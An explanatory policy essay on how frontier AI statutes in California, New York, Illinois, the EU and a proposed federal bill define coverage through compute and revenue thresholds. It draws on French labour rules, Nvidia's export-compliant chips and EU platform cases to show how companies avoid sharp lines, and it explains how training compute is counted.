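# Drafting AI regulation that is hard to evade: definitions, thresholds and loopholes in frontier AI law

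## What a coverage definition does and how companies escape one

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety and disclosure duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Most of these duties concern the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or enormous property damage. Developers must publish how they handle that risk and report serious incidents to a public agency. California, New York and Illinois, the three states covered in John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), have enacted such laws. The European Union has related rules in its much broader AI Act, and members of the US Congress have proposed several national versions.

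Each of these laws has a coverage definition, which sets out the models and companies its frontier duties apply to. Whether a company has these duties depends only on that definition, however dangerous or harmless its model may be. A company that wants to avoid the duties will therefore read the definition first.

### How a frontier AI law is built

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern that the other two states followed. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic calculation by a computer. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning.

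A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it.

The duties then fall in two layers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A smaller developer's transparency report need only give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarize for the state the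 risks from its internal use of its own models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

Exceptions narrow this coverage. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments added exemptions of this sort and limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that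 cause actual harm. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

In California, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois cap the civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both of these clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report in New York breaks the law but faces no fine under the clause.

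### Proxies and their two errors

Legislators care about the danger of catastrophe, which nobody can measure on the day training starts. Developers can count operations, so laws use training compute as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for that danger. Annual revenue is also a proxy, for a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance.

SB 53 lists qualities that make a proxy attractive. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute figure does well on the first two criteria because developers plan and pay for training runs in advance, but less well on verification because the developer keeps the records.

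Any proxy is over-inclusive, covering some models that pose no serious danger, and under-inclusive, missing some that do. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a model trained with twice that amount may be clumsy and harmless, while a model trained with half of it may be able to give someone real help building a weapon. Raising the threshold spares more harmless models but also lets more dangerous ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, legislators need a proxy that tracks the danger more closely.

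A fixed compute threshold covers more low-risk models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the 10^26 threshold to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had reached it then, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. She cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. She calls the result a "compliance tax" because developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk must also produce frameworks, audits and reports.

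That description is too strong for the state laws. A company below $500 million in revenue does not need a framework or an audit in any of the three states. It must produce the short transparency report, report incidents, be honest about risk and give whistleblowers some protection. The complaint is stronger where the duties are heavier, as they are for large companies in Illinois, because the harm of covering a company by mistake depends on what the law then requires of it.

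California's legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion for now to avoid over-inclusion. It wrote in its findings that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that models from such companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case "additional legislation may be needed".

### Four responses by a well-funded company

A company with money and good lawyers can respond to an unwelcome duty by changing its conduct, reinterpreting the law, refusing to obey it, or getting it changed.

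Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to fall outside a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. It is lawful unless a clause forbids it. For example, a developer could train a powerful model with more than 10^26 operations, then distil it by training a smaller model on its outputs with a tenth of the compute. The smaller model inherits much of the ability, but on an ordinary reading of SB 53 it is not a frontier model, so the developer can release it without a transparency report. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. Intent to avoid the rule is hard to prove because developers also distil models to make them cheaper to run.

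In reinterpretation, a company keeps its conduct the same and argues that a term in the definition doesn't cover it. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, mostly on computer code, and sells it as a programming tool. Its lawyers could argue that the model is not "designed for generality of output", so it is not a foundation model and therefore not a frontier model. The argument looks weak if the model also writes essays and answers medical questions. But the company can act on it, and publish nothing, until someone with authority rejects it.

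The bluntest response is to ignore the duty and accept the penalty. A large frontier developer that never published a framework in New York could face a first fine of $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in that tier. Failing to file the separate disclosure statement that New York requires costs another $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The first version of New York's law had caps ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum reported before the amendments. A public lawsuit would also bring embarrassment and scrutiny. The temptation not to comply looks limited while the duties are mainly about disclosure, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 passed. It would grow if a duty delayed a profitable release.

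Finally, a company can lobby to change the text. According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers amended the Illinois bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The amendments clarified who may act as auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Such changes don't necessarily help companies escape the law. Clear qualifications for auditors may improve the audit, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill, though its rules would bind Anthropic itself. But outsiders may struggle to judge an amendment, because the same one can contain both a helpful clarification and a loophole.

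Careful drafting helps more against some of the four than others. Tighter definitions can prevent reinterpretation and much avoidance, but they won't deter a company that faces only a small fine, and legislators can later amend them.

### Rules and standards

The easiest response depends partly on how the law draws its line. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes the test in advance, usually with a number. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the judgement until afterwards. The 10^26 figure is a rule. The original RAISE Act contained a standard that would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text that replaced it in 2026 has no such ban.

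Under a rule, a developer knows before training whether the duties will apply. It also knows exactly where to stop to avoid them, which makes avoidance easy. A standard has no exact cutoff, so a developer that scales back its conduct slightly cannot be sure it has escaped the duties. But a standard also leaves honest companies uncertain and allows more room for reinterpretation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, shows how much a standard can depend on judgement. It would have independent verifiers assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases and a regulator worried about pandemics will weigh those benefits and risks differently,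 even if both act in good faith.

Laws often combine rules and standards. As Maldonado summarises Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, the Act's category for the most capable models. This threshold is a rule, but the developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which requires judgement. The American state laws use a rule to decide who is covered and standards to define the duties, with words such as "material" and "substantially modified".

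### The main texts side by side

States and countries that broadly agree on the aims of frontier regulation still disagree about definitions and scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, observes that such details have often hindered legislation. California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless converged. New York's law originally paired the 10^26 compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment adopting California's wording, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's SB 53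 on both the compute threshold and the revenue test. Illinois used the same two numbers in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

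Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own bill, the draft AEGIS Act. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is private, and the size figures attached to it come from Baker Botts' description, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The draft may differ from that framework.

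Position in November 2026:

| Text | Compute figure | Company-size test | Who may change the figure | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | For the heavier duties: revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | The Legislature. The Department of Technology recommends changes yearly, starting by 1 January 2027 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
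| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | The Legislature. An office in the Department of Financial Services recommends updates yearly from 2028; its rulemaking clause gives no express power over the figure | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | The General Assembly. The state emergency management agency recommends updates yearly from 2029 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
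| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption that the developer may rebut | None | The European Commission, by delegated act | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, with affiliates. Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation and only upward; otherwise Congress | In committee; not enacted |
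| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | No public figure; the June framework covers "very large models" | In the June framework: more than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | No public text | Private draft; not introduced |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model, earned $200 million last year and spent $4 billion on AI development over three years is not a large frontier developer in any of those states, but it would be one under the FRONTIER Act.

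That bill would also displace much of the state law in the table. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes a clause that would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and a sponsor in the next Congress would have to reintroduce it and could change its definitions.

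## What companies have done when a rule had a sharp line

Economists call a threshold a notch when crossing it makes costs jump. A company that would otherwise end up just past a notch will stay below it if complying would cost more than the profit it gives up by staying small.

Suppose obeying a law costs a firm €50,000 a year once it has 50 employees. Close to a firm's ideal size, the last few workers add little profit, so the loss from stopping early starts small and grows roughly with the square of the number of workers forgone. If the loss is €500 times that square, a firm with an ideal size of 54 loses 500 × 5² = €12,500 by stopping at 49, which leaves it €37,500 better off than if it grew and complied. At an ideal size of 59, the loss is 500 × 10² = €50,000, so the firm does equally well either way. At 69, the loss is €200,000, so the firm grows and pays to comply.

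Firms therefore cluster at 49, which economists call bunching, and leave a gap between 50 and 58. Lowering the cost of compliance narrows the gap, but less than proportionally. Cutting that cost by three-quarters, to €12,500 a year, would only halve the gap.

### The French 50-employee rule

French labour law places extra duties on a firm when it reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Large layoffs also become more expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these rules from firms' behaviour. They used tax records for every French firm from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year, and focused on about 200,000 manufacturers.

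The number of firms normally falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than the line predicts from around 46 employees, with a peak at 49, and then fewer until about 59, where the line resumes at a lower level. The excess and the shortfall reflect firms that stopped growing. The lower line shows that firms past the threshold are smaller than they would otherwise be, as if each worker had become slightly more expensive.

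To turn this shape into a cost, the economists modelled a manager of ability α who employs n workers at wage w and produces αf(n). Up to 49 workers, profit is αf(n) − wn. Above 49, the wage bill rises by a factor τ and the firm pays a fixed charge F. A manager is indifferent between stopping at 49 and growing to the best larger size n* when

αf(49) − 49w = αf(n*) − τwn* − F.

Less able managers who would otherwise have employed more than 49 workers stop at 49, while more able ones keep growing and pay the extra costs. Garicano and colleagues estimated the values of τ and F that best reproduced the break in the line. The extra cost per worker, τ, was 2.3% of wages. The fixed cost, F, was negative, a saving of about 94% of one worker's annual wage, perhaps because the required record-keeping also helps firms run better. At 50 workers the net cost is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one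 worker's annual wage. At 59 workers it is roughly €13,900 a year.

Firms just below the threshold were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% of firms with exactly 49 employees had 49 again the next year, while 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size. Many firms got more out of their existing workers. Just below the threshold, annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, and investment per worker also rose.

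The overall cost is much less certain than the bunching. Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. But Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the same threshold and estimated a one-off cost of about a year's salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%. They estimate that removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues reasonably reply that a firm that has already paid a one-off cost has no reason to avoid the threshold again, yet firms that had employed 50 or more people in the previous five years still clustered at 49. But their own estimate of the cost ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% of wages, depending on how quickly they assume returns fall as a firm grows.

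Some firms may have stayed below 50 only on paper. An owner could split a company of 60 into two companies of 30. Splitting can't explain all of the break, because it also appears among stand-alone firms. But the break weakens when the economists add each group's subsidiaries together, which suggests that some owners did restructure. Employers may also have misreported their size, since the tax records rely on what they declare. The break is less clear in a second dataset built from records of individual workers.

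Other thresholds have produced no visible bunching. *Adults in the room?* (2023), a study of Norwegian firms that a reform exempted from compulsory audits, found no cluster below the revenue limit. This may be because owners can't control revenue as precisely as they can stop hiring at 49 employees. Firms may also have had little reason to avoid the audit. Garicano and colleagues note that studies in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India also found little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes, possibly because of overlapping thresholds, uneven enforcement or poor employment data.

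### Chips built to fit export limits

The clearest case in AI comes from hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under its main test, the rule covered chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was a data exchange rate with other chips of 600 gigabytes a second.

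Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power and a link of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later reduced the link speed of its faster H100 too, and called the result the H800.

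By slowing the link between chips, Nvidia gave up the performance its customers could most easily do without. The link's speed matters mostly when thousands of chips work together on one training run, and good engineers can work around some of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

These are approximate values for the main data-centre versions, based on Nvidia's published specifications:

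| Chip | Processing score | Score per mm² of chip | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and controlled chips with a processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), of 4,800 or more. This brought both the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS also saw that buyers could combine large numbers of smaller chips, each below 4,800, so it added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A lighter tier, with an advance-notice procedure,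 covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which kept it just outside the lighter tier. It was far weaker than an H100 at training, but it beat the H100 on memory speed, which largely determines how fast a chip can generate text with a finished model. BIS had fixed the gap in the 2022 test but left memory speed out of the new one.

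Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff, she would control it the next day. But the A800 had been available for almost a year before BIS restricted it, and the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. That requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed. A few months later the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

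The administration then loosened the policy further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, a BIS rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia had spent three years designing chips to fit the government's limits, but the H200 already existed and fits well inside both of the new ones.

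By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, so it is still unclear how the looser limit will affect China's computing power.

### Renting the chips instead

These limits applied to the chips themselves, but a developer mainly needs their computing power. Before November 2026, US rules required licences for shipments to roughly 40 countries, and for shipments anywhere to companies headquartered in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned in a country such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top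 ten importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers.

The October 2023 rule covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The legality of such rental depended on whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording always prohibited these arrangements. Companies had built a large business on the narrower reading, and for three years nobody with authority clearly rejected it.

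On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule that deals with rental directly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

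The rule addresses several obvious ways around that number. Capacity spread over several data centres counts together if the sites share resources or workloads. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before it ships. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it starts serving a restricted customer after the chips have arrived.

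But 12 million is still a sharp line. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. In 90 days it could do about 2 × 10^24 operations of training, roughly a fiftieth of the frontier threshold in the American state laws. It could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers. As the law firms describe the rule, this appears to stay under the limit, although training a single large model across sites that don't work together would be difficult. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, which gives customers a reason to describe their work that way.

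The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rental. WilmerHale says the interim rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the existing statute. If a court found that BIS had exceeded that authority, careful definitions would not protect the rule.

### Counting browsers and users in Europe

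Nvidia changed its products to get under a threshold. Companies facing the EU's Digital Markets Act have also argued about what its thresholds apply to. The Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services stand between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The result can depend on whether a company is treated as offering one large service or several small ones.

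Apple told regulators that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. On that view, Apple would still have been a gatekeeper for the iPhone version, but the browser duties would not have applied on iPads or Macs. Apple cited differences in features, such as a sidebar missing from the iPhone version, and data on how people browse on each device.

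The European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) rejected Apple's argument that Safari is a separate service on each type of device. The Act's annex separates services of the same kind if people use them for different purposes. The Commission found that people use Safari on every device to reach web content, and that the differences Apple described came from the devices. It also quoted the line "Same Safari. Different device" from Apple's own website.

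Apple made a similar claim about its five App Stores and went to court over it, but did not contest the Safari finding there. The General Court (2026) ruled against Apple in July 2026. The judges noted that the Act's definition of an app store does not mention the device, and that the Act's recitals call for technology-neutral definitions. Evidence that people download different apps on a watch and a phone did not show that they use the stores for different purposes. The court added that the Commission may weigh all relevant factors to stop companies from circumventing the Act, which prohibits splitting services to stay under a threshold.

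Yet the Commission accepted in the same decision that Apple had five separate operating systems. The Act defines an operating system as software that controls a device's basic functions, so the device mattered in that case. The iPad's system, iPadOS, was therefore not covered at first because it did not meet the thresholds on its own. The Commission added it the following year after a market investigation, using its power to designate services that are important gateways even if they fall below the thresholds.

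A platform can also fall below a threshold by actually reducing its number of users. In 2025, Facebook Marketplace became the first service that the European Commission removed from the law's scope because it no longer met the thresholds. Its owner, Meta, had acted to curb selling by businesses there, and the site had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. It's impossible to tell from the count alone whether this was avoidance or exactly what lawmakers would want from a site meant for private sellers.

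Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties to deal with illegal content and other risks. Platforms publish their own counts. Telegram reported 41 million users in February 2024, but that August it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The February figure is close enough to the threshold to raise suspicion, but outsiders can't check it without Telegram's data.

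The fashion retailer Zalando disputed who counts as a user. It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting counts as a platform under the Act. Zalando estimated that the platform had about 30 million users, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The Commission counted all 83 million visitors. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only its own goods. Under that reasoning, a company that can't tell which users saw only the exempt part of its business must count them all. Zalando said it would appeal.

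### From chips to training runs

Anyone could see that the H20 sat 32 points below a limit because a chip's specifications are public and any customer can test them. A training run happens inside a company, and its total operations are known only from the developer's own records. If a developer stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 operations to stay below the 10^26 threshold, nobody outside would know unless it published the number. Bunching among French firms could be detected because the tax office held a figure for every firm. No public body holds one for every training run, and so few developers work near the threshold that a statistical test would have little data to use. A lack of visible bunching at 10^26 would therefore be weak evidence that developers aren't deliberately staying below it.

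Nvidia also had more at stake than AI developers do. Without the A800 and H20, it would have lost most of its data-centre sales to China. A large AI developer that crosses 10^26 operations has to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, eventually pay for an audit. A company planning a run at three times the threshold probably wouldn't cut it by two-thirds to avoid those duties, but one planning a run 5% over might trim it, since the model would lose little ability. If legislators attached heavier duties to the same threshold, such as a delay before release, companies would be tempted to shrink larger runs too.

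The chip rules also show that a limit works better when companies can't meet it without making their product much worse. The first limit failed quickly because chipmakers could lower link speed with little loss of performance. Lowering processing power, however, made the H20 a much worse chip for training. By the same reasoning, the number of training operations looks like a good measure for AI models, as long as developers can't get similar ability with far fewer operations. Distillation already lets them do this to some extent.

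An AI developer could easily make a similar argument to Apple's. It could train one base model, adapt it for coding, medicine and customer service, and claim to have three products that each need separate assessment. The European cases suggest that the outcome would depend on how the law defines a model. Apple lost on browsers and app stores, and won on operating systems, largely because of how the Act described each one. If a frontier law doesn't specify what counts as one model, a regulator or judge will have to decide.

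The cloud-rental rule partly addresses the secrecy of training runs by relying on the data centre's owner, who can see how many chips a customer has rented even without knowing what the customer does with them. A frontier law could similarly have cloud companies confirm a developer's figures. That would work less well for developers that run their own data centres, because they would again hold the only records.

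## How training compute is counted

A developer must calculate for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations. The laws leave several steps of the calculation open, so two engineers acting in good faith could count the same training run and disagree about whether it crossed the threshold.

### Why legislators chose compute

A model generally becomes more capable as its developer makes it larger and trains it on more data, both of which take more operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists practical advantages of using compute: it is essential to training, it is objective, and a developer can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

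Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Reaching 10^25 would cost about $14 million.

Because compute is only a proxy for danger, Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise legislators to be ready to replace both the metric and the threshold value.

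### Where the two figures came from

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, California legislators had copied the figure into SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They later used the same words in SB 53.

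SB 1047 also required a covered model's training compute to be worth more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This test covers fewer models as prices fall. If the chip in the example above rented for $1.40 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $97 million and would not be covered. SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper chips don't take a model out of its scope.

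It is less clear why the EU chose 10^25. The AI Act's recitals, which set out the reasons for its provisions, describe compute as a relevant measure of capability but don't explain the number. When negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU threshold was therefore just below the best model of the day, while the American one was well above it. The tenfold gap may be due more to whether each threshold was meant to cover existing models than to any disagreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

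### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, a computer first runs the model forwards to predict the next token. Each parameter, one of the model's adjustable numbers, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations for each. Total training compute, C, is therefore roughly

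C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. But developers usually follow this first stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process rewards the better attempts. If that adds 10%, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

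The formula omits the computation needed to compare each token with others in the same passage, and this computation grows with the passage's length. Suppose the model above has a width of 16,384, meaning that it represents each token internally with 16,384 numbers. On passages of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons would add about 4%, raising the total from 9.6 × 10^25 to almost exactly 10^26. On passages 16 times as long, they would add about 67%.

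The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the same formula for large models and explain in a footnote when a model is large enough. The footnote appears to be mistaken, because it checks the passage length against the number of parameters, whereas the 2020 paper it cites, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, uses the model's width. Under the footnote as written, almost any modern model would count as large enough, even if the comparisons between tokens added two-thirds to its compute.

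Many recent models need a larger adjustment because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, a routing component chooses a few blocks of parameters to use, so P should be the number in use. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all parameters gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

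The Commission gives the short formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on each pass through the model, and has no version for mixture-of-experts models. But its more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the lower figure for V3 because idle parameters perform no operations.

Even the word "operation" leaves some room for argument. Chips commonly perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. A developer that counted each pair as one operation would replace the 6 in the formula with a 3 and count a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations as 9.5 × 10^25. The argument is weak, since chipmakers count two when they advertise a chip's speed. But SB 53 doesn't rule it out, because it doesn't define "operation". The drafters could have adapted the definition in Biden's order.

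### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also work from its chips:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of training in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so U is usually well below 100%.

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations. At 25% utilisation they would perform 9.7 × 10^25, and at 40% they would perform 1.6 × 10^26. The run crosses the American threshold of 10^26 operations at about 26% utilisation, so a small error in estimating utilisation can change the conclusion about whether the law applies.

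Utilisation is also easy to misunderstand. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be 95% while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. The Commission's formula requires the share of peak speed, but its guidelines refer only to the "average percentage of GPU utilisation".

DeepSeek's figures can be used to check the two methods against each other. The company reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second, those chips could have performed 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so the 3.3 × 10^24 from the first method implies a utilisation of 34%. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast. Against that higher peak, utilisation was about 17%. Either utilisation gives the right total when paired with its own peak speed, but pairing 17% with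 the lower peak would halve the total.

The two methods can also give different totals when chips repeat work. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter for each token, which raises a total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations to 1.28 × 10^26. The European Commission tells developers not to count recalculation. SB 53 refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, which on a literal reading includes every operation the chips performed.

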